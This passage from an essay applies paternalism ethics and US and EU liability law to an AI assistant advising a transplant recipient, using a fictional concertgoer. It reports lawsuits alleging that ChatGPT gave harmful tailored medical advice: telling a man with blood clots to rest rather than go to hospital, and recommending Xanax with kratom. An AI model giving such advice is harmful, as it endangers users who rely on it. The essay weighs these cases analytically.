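Suppose she writes instead, "I've had all my vaccines, so I'm as safe as anyone." This is probably false, because her drugs weaken her response to vaccines. If the assistant accepted it, she would be taking a risk she hadn't chosen.

Feinberg discussed a patient who asks for a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly believes the drug is harmless, a doctor who refuses isn't overriding a choice to accept the harm. If the patient knows about the harm and thinks the pleasure is worth it, the doctor and patient disagree about values, and Feinberg saw much less reason to interfere.

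The assistant could find out which kind of case this is by correcting the mistake and then asking about her choice: "Your transplant drugs can stop vaccines from working well. Would you still skip the mask if your vaccine had hardly worked?" If she would, the mistake doesn't affect her decision; otherwise, the correction has changed her mind without any pressure.

The assistant may also be wrong. Its record could be out of date, or her transplant team may have measured a strong response to the vaccine. It should ask why she thinks she is protected before concluding that she has misunderstood.

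If she rejects the correction without giving a reason, the assistant's response should depend on the danger. It can still help her get to the concert, because her chance of severe illness there is small. If she wants to book a live yellow fever vaccine because she believes that her kidney protects her from infection, the assistant shouldn't help. That mistake could kill her, and a clinician would have to approve the vaccine anyway.

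When a user's judgement seems impaired, the assistant should wait before acting on the request. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and asks for next-day flights to Iceland. The approved response doesn't search for flights, and encourages the user to rest and to talk to a professional or someone he trusts. Suppose the concertgoer is having steroid infusions and writes at four in the morning that she has become immune to everything and wants tickets for the whole tour. The assistant should hold off buying them and urge her to call her transplant team straight away, because the steroids may be affecting her mind. If she still wants the tickets once she is well, the assistant should buy them.

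### Her choice endangers someone else

Three days after the concert, she has a sore throat. She plans to visit a friend who had a stem cell transplant last month. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the sore throat comes from a virus, a 20% chance that she would pass the virus on during the visit, and a 10% chance that it would then make her friend severely ill:

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.016, or 1.6%

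That is 40 times the risk she took by going to the concert without a mask. It is also a risk to someone else, so Mill's objection to paternalism doesn't apply. The assistant should be much firmer than it was about the mask: "Please don't visit today. Your friend has very little protection, and this could put her in intensive care. Could you call her instead?" It should also remind the concertgoer to tell her own transplant team about the sore throat.

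Her friend could choose to accept some risk, but only if she knows about the sore throat. The friend's doctors may also forbid the visit, because an infection could spread to other patients on the ward. The assistant could therefore offer to draft a message that explains the symptoms and asks whether to postpone.

An AI assistant shouldn't contact a user's friend or a hospital on its own, even when a third person is in danger. It may have misread the situation, and people would stop telling it about their symptoms if it might report them. OpenAI tells its models to stay within the tasks that the user has agreed to, and not to act as enforcers of laws or morality.

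The assistant can still refuse to take part in a deception. If the concertgoer asks it to write "I'm feeling great, see you at three!", it should decline, because the message would deprive her friend of the chance to protect herself. It is less clear whether it should also refuse to book the taxi. Anthropic wants Claude to consider whether a risk falls only on people who have consented to it, and the friend may not have, which counts in favour of refusing. But the concertgoer could easily call a taxi herself, and she may have told her friend about the sore throat by phone. The assistant should ask whether her friend knows, and refuse to book the taxi if she says she doesn't intend to tell her.

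## Who is liable when tailored or general advice causes harm

If the concertgoer becomes severely ill after the concert and wants to sue the company behind her assistant, her case would depend on what the assistant told her. It might have repeated the public advice to carry on as normal, even though it had her transplant on file. Or it might have tailored its advice incorrectly, telling her when she tested positive for COVID-19 to take Paxlovid with her usual dose of tacrolimus, which caused the tacrolimus to rise to toxic levels. Her lawyers would have to rely on legal claims much older than chatbots, and American courts have barely begun to decide how those claims apply.

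### The rule for books

In 1988, two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both needed liver transplants, and they sued the American publisher. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against them. It held that product liability law covers physical objects, not the ideas in a book, and that a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts. The judges feared that such a duty would discourage people from sharing ideas.

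The same decision left room for exceptions. Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass, and the judges suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product. Putnam also hadn't written the book and knew nothing about its readers, whereas an AI company trains the model that writes the answer and may hold the reader's medical records. The decision therefore helps a company most when its assistant passes on a health agency's page unchanged, and least when the assistant writes advice for one person.

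### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the concertgoer would have to show that the company owed her reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused her harm. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) times the loss (L):

B < P × L

This resembles the action threshold, except that the burden falls on the company. Suppose a court would value her illness at $5 million, a mask would halve her risk of 4 in 10,000, and she would follow advice to wear one 40% of the time. The advice would prevent an expected 0.0004 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $5 million = $400 of harm, compared with $40 for an average attendee. Adding a sentence costs the company almost nothing, although too many warnings make each one less effective. Omitting the sentence is much harder to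 defend if the company knows about the transplant.

In the English case *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a garage worker with one good eye lost it when a chip of metal flew from a bolt he was hammering. His employer didn't normally supply goggles for this work. The House of Lords held that it should have given him some because it knew that an injury to his good eye would blind him. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but they also consider what a defendant knew about the person at risk.

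Her harder task would be to prove that the missing advice caused her illness. American courts usually require the probability of causation to be above 50%. Even if she would certainly have worn the mask, it would have prevented only half of such illnesses, which is not quite enough. She would also have to show that she caught the virus at the concert and not on the bus. Causation would be easier to prove in the Paxlovid case because a blood test would show the toxic level of tacrolimus. But a wrong answer isn't necessarily careless, so she would still have to show that a reasonable company would have prevented it, perhaps by checking for drug interactions.

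### Defective products and missing warnings

A design defect claim doesn't require proof of carelessness. In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The concertgoer could argue that a consumer expects an assistant with access to her records to use them. In the Paxlovid case, she could point to a safer design, because ordinary software has checked for drug interactions for decades.

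She would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that a judge allowed most of a family's claims against Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. That was an early ruling in one trial court, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a review of a similar suit against OpenAI by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes the product liability theories as untested.

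Companies must also warn consumers about dangers they know of or could discover. A drug company can usually meet this duty by warning the doctor, but people may use a chatbot without a doctor involved. Published tests in which chatbots missed emergencies make it harder for a company to argue that it couldn't have known about the danger. For the transplant recipient, an adequate warning might need to say that the assistant doesn't always take her medicines into account.

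### Misrepresentation and unlicensed practice

A misrepresentation claim requires a false statement on which the user reasonably relied. A user would have a weak claim if the assistant said "Health officials advise people to carry on as normal", because that is true, and a stronger one if it added "that makes it safe for you". The statement "You can take Paxlovid with tacrolimus as usual" is plainly false. Users can also sue over a company's advertising, for example if it promised that the assistant would account for their medical history.

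US states forbid people to practise medicine without a licence, and advice is more likely to count as practice, rather than information, if it is personal. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a publisher of investment newsletters didn't have to register as an investment adviser as long as his advice was impersonal. By analogy, an AI assistant comes closer to practising medicine when it diagnoses one user's symptoms than when it repeats public health advice, as a publisher might.

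Private plaintiffs can sometimes use licensing laws to support a negligence claim. In California, breaking a safety law creates a presumption of negligence if the breach caused the injury, the law aimed to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim was among the people it protects. The company then has to show that it took reasonable care.

| Claim | General advice to a user whose transplant is on file | Tailored advice that is wrong |
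|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Knowledge strengthens the claim, but causation is hard to prove | Causation is easier, but she must show carelessness |
| Design defect | The assistant had the record and didn't use it | A safer design was feasible |
| Failure to warn | No notice that the advice ignored her transplant | No notice that drug advice might be wrong |
| Misrepresentation | Weak if the general advice was accurate | Stronger if it stated something false |
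| Unlicensed practice | Weak, because the advice resembles publishing | Stronger, because it resembles diagnosis or treatment |

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

*Winters v. OpenAI*, which Scott Winters filed in San Francisco in July 2026, is mainly about tailored advice. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), the 55-year-old pastor had told ChatGPT about his bowel and prostate problems and uploaded medical records. After he began having severe dizzy spells in June 2025, ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed a nervous system disorder and encouraged him to rest in a recliner instead of going to hospital. On 13 July, doctors found large blood clots in both his lungs. Hours earlier, he alleges, ChatGPT had dismissed tenderness in his groin as harmless.

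Winters makes eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unlicensed practice and invasion of privacy. One is against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Winters has no separate claim for misrepresentation, but he accuses OpenAI, under California's unfair competition law, of deceiving consumers. He also argues that ChatGPT collected extensive data about his symptoms but didn't act on it responsibly, an allegation especially relevant to higher-risk users.

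The complaint also contains facts that OpenAI could use in its defense. Winters alleges that his doctors blamed the clots on immobility, but they also thought that earlier, smaller clots might have caused some of his dizziness. If so, the clots may have begun before ChatGPT advised him to rest, and his better argument would be that it delayed his diagnosis. Paramedics who examined him on 8 June thought he was stable. He also cites a California law that bars AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice, but it took effect in January 2026, almost six months after his emergency.

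OpenAI responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. The company added that treating chatbots as the sole explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue. The article describes the case as reportedly the first to argue that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, but another family had made a similar argument two months earlier.

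That family's son, Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died in May 2025 after taking alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug. His parents sued in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had recommended combining Xanax with kratom on the day he died. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) reports that they also allege ChatGPT had stored a record of his "severe" substance use disorder and had warned earlier in the same conversation that mixing sedatives could stop a person breathing. If the parents can prove both claims, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

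The parents make nine claims, including wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn and negligence based on unlicensed practice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. Withdrawing a model protects future users but does not resolve a claim over harm it allegedly caused earlier.

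CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported in September 2026 on a third California suit, which alleges that ChatGPT broke state law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health problems. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a fourth, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that prevented her seizures, and that she died. The fourth suit resembles the Paxlovid example because the alleged harm came from advice about one patient's drug.

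Other lawsuits focus on missing safeguards for visibly vulnerable users. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it made them worse.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations in any of these suits are true. In February, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 earlier cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* explains that the cases share questions of law and fact, including whether GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was defective. Coordination makes such cases quicker to manage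 but does not decide their merits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the same proceeding.

### When software becomes a medical device

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges that intention from advertising and design as well as the maker's description, so saying "this is not medical advice" isn't enough on its own to keep software from being a medical device. In January 2026, the agency revised its guidance on clinical decision support and on general wellness products.

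Congress has exempted some decision support from device regulation. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
- The professional can check the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

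The third condition excludes assistants for patients. A program that warns the concertgoer's doctor about Paxlovid and tacrolimus, and shows its sources, may qualify for this exemption, but it doesn't qualify if it gives the warning to the concertgoer herself.

The FDA's wellness policy covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, such as a sleep or exercise app. General tips on staying well in winter would probably fit. It is less clear whether advice to one transplant recipient on preventing infection would, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against many low-risk functions. Software that told her how to change her tacrolimus dose would be much more likely to need the agency's review. A general-purpose chatbot can give all three kinds of advice in one conversation, which makes rules based on a product's intended use hard to apply.

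Regulation can also protect a company from some lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims over a device's safety. A company that keeps its assistant outside device regulation avoids the expense of approval but also gives up this protection.

### State laws and the Federal Trade Commission

California's new licensing law applies to the companies that develop or deploy an AI system and covers both the system's advertising and its behaviour. An assistant that called itself "Dr Smith" would clearly be a problem. Winters reads the law much more broadly, arguing that a confident clinical tone can also imply a licence. That reading could make it risky for an assistant to give the transplant recipient a clear recommendation.

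Other states have similar rules. In 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, and Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental healthcare. Pennsylvania used its ordinary licensing law in a case over a chatbot character called Emilie, which allegedly claimed to be a doctor and to have attended medical school. Cooley's *AI Chatbots Medical Claims Draw Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes that unlicensed practice appears easy to prove, since claiming to have a licence may be enough.

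Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix report that the suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and that the alleged harms include dangerous medical advice. The attorneys general can argue that the company misled the public without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular person's illness.

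The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can likewise act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission has not found that either company broke the law. Even if it does, it usually requires a company to change its conduct, so an injured user would normally still have to sue for compensation.

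### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products. An assistant launched in 2025 might come under the new rules after a major update, because the directive can treat a substantially modified product as new.

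An injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the particular needs of its intended users. This would help a user of an app for transplant patients, but a user of a general chatbot might first have to show that the company intended it for people like her.

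The directive also says that information is not a product, which allows an argument like the one over the mushroom book. In a 2021 case, an Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a severe skin reaction. The EU's highest court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the physical newspaper. An AI company may argue that its answers are also just information. The user could reply that the defect lies in the software that produced them, and courts have not yet settled the point.

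EU medical device rules again depend on what the maker intends the software to do. In 2017, the same court held that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses is a medical device, at least for that function. Checking the concertgoer's antiviral against her tacrolimus could therefore bring part of an assistant under these rules. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions generally has to pass an assessment by an outside body before sale, and the requirements are stricter when a wrong decision could cause more harm.

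### What disclaimers can do

A disclaimer can warn users, limit what they can sue for, or support a company's argument that its product isn't for medical use, but it is fairly weak at all three. Winters quotes the notice under ChatGPT's answers, "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info," and argues that it was inadequate. The notice didn't indicate which answers might be wrong or how serious a mistake could be. In the experiment by Zhou, Tu and colleagues, fuller warnings didn't make people more confident overall about when to rely on a model.

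Disclaimers within answers have also become rarer. In 2025, Sonali Sharma and colleagues reported that the share of chatbots' medical answers with a disclaimer had fallen from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97%. Winters alleges that disclaimers also became rarer in his own conversations as he came to rely on ChatGPT. Hansen writes in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* that ChatGPT told Winters to consult a doctor only in an early conversation. But the complaint records a later suggestion to discuss his symptoms with a neurologist, although it alleges that ChatGPT then gave its own analysis.

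Courts don't always enforce terms that limit a company's liability. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's supreme court rejected a waiver that a hospital had required a patient to sign before admission. It reasoned that he needed an essential service and had no power to negotiate. A chatbot user can't negotiate either, but a court might not consider a chatbot essential. Under the new EU directive, a company can't exclude its liability by contract.

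A disclaimer is also less convincing when it contradicts what the product promises. A company that invites a woman to connect her transplant records, and promises advice that takes them into account, will have a hard time arguing that she shouldn't have relied on that advice. A specific notice would protect both her and the company better. For example, the assistant could say, "I can't check whether this antiviral is safe with tacrolimus. Ask your transplant team before you take it."

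### Whether companies are better off not knowing

The clearest analysis of how liability discourages tailored advice concerns doctors. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the American legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen considered eight scenarios. The AI recommends either standard or unusual care, it is either right or wrong, and the doctor either follows or rejects its advice. They concluded that the doctor would probably be liable in only two:

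- The AI correctly recommends standard care, the doctor rejects it, and the patient is harmed.
- The AI wrongly recommends unusual care, the doctor follows it, and the patient is harmed.

A doctor who sticks to standard care is therefore fairly safe, even if the AI recommended something better. The scholars warned that this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Kevin Tobia and colleagues later found some support for this concern in an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged similar cases. Following an AI's advice to give standard care reduced a doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting its advice to give unusual care did not.

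By the same logic, an AI company might prefer its assistant to repeat official advice to everybody. But a doctor's standard of care depends on the patient, and giving a transplant recipient the advice meant for healthy people would depart from it. If courts hold assistants to anything like that standard, repeating general advice to a user whose transplant is on file won't be legally safe for the company.

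A company might instead try not to learn about the transplant. OpenAI has already used lack of knowledge as a defence in a different kind of case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is much weaker when a user has typed her diagnosis into the chat.

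In the fictional concert season, about two of the highly vulnerable people would become severely ill if none of them wore masks, and about one if they all did. Suppose they would all wear a mask if the assistant advised it, and a successful claim costs the company $5 million. The claimants' chances of winning below are invented.

| Company's approach | Severe illnesses | Chance that an injured user wins | Expected payout |
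|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks about health and gives general advice | 2 | 2% | $200,000 |
| Asks and tailors its advice | 1 | 10% | $500,000 |
| Has the records but gives general advice | 2 | 20% | $2 million |

On these numbers, tailoring prevents one severe illness but costs the company $300,000 more than never asking. Holding the records and ignoring them is worst for everyone. If courts decide that a reasonable company would have asked, users of the assistant that never asks could win more often, and tailoring becomes cheaper once their chance of winning exceeds 5%. Courts can decide this under negligence law, which covers dangers that a defendant should have known about as well as those it did know about.

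The remedies plaintiffs seek could also push companies away from tailoring. Winters wants the court to order fixed refusals for questions about diagnosis and treatment. Such a rule might have sent him to a doctor sooner, but it could stop an assistant from warning the transplant recipient about Paxlovid. A better rule would make companies liable for ignoring health information they hold or could easily ask for. It would also give some protection to companies that follow current specialist guidance, test their advice on higher-risk users and record how they reached it.
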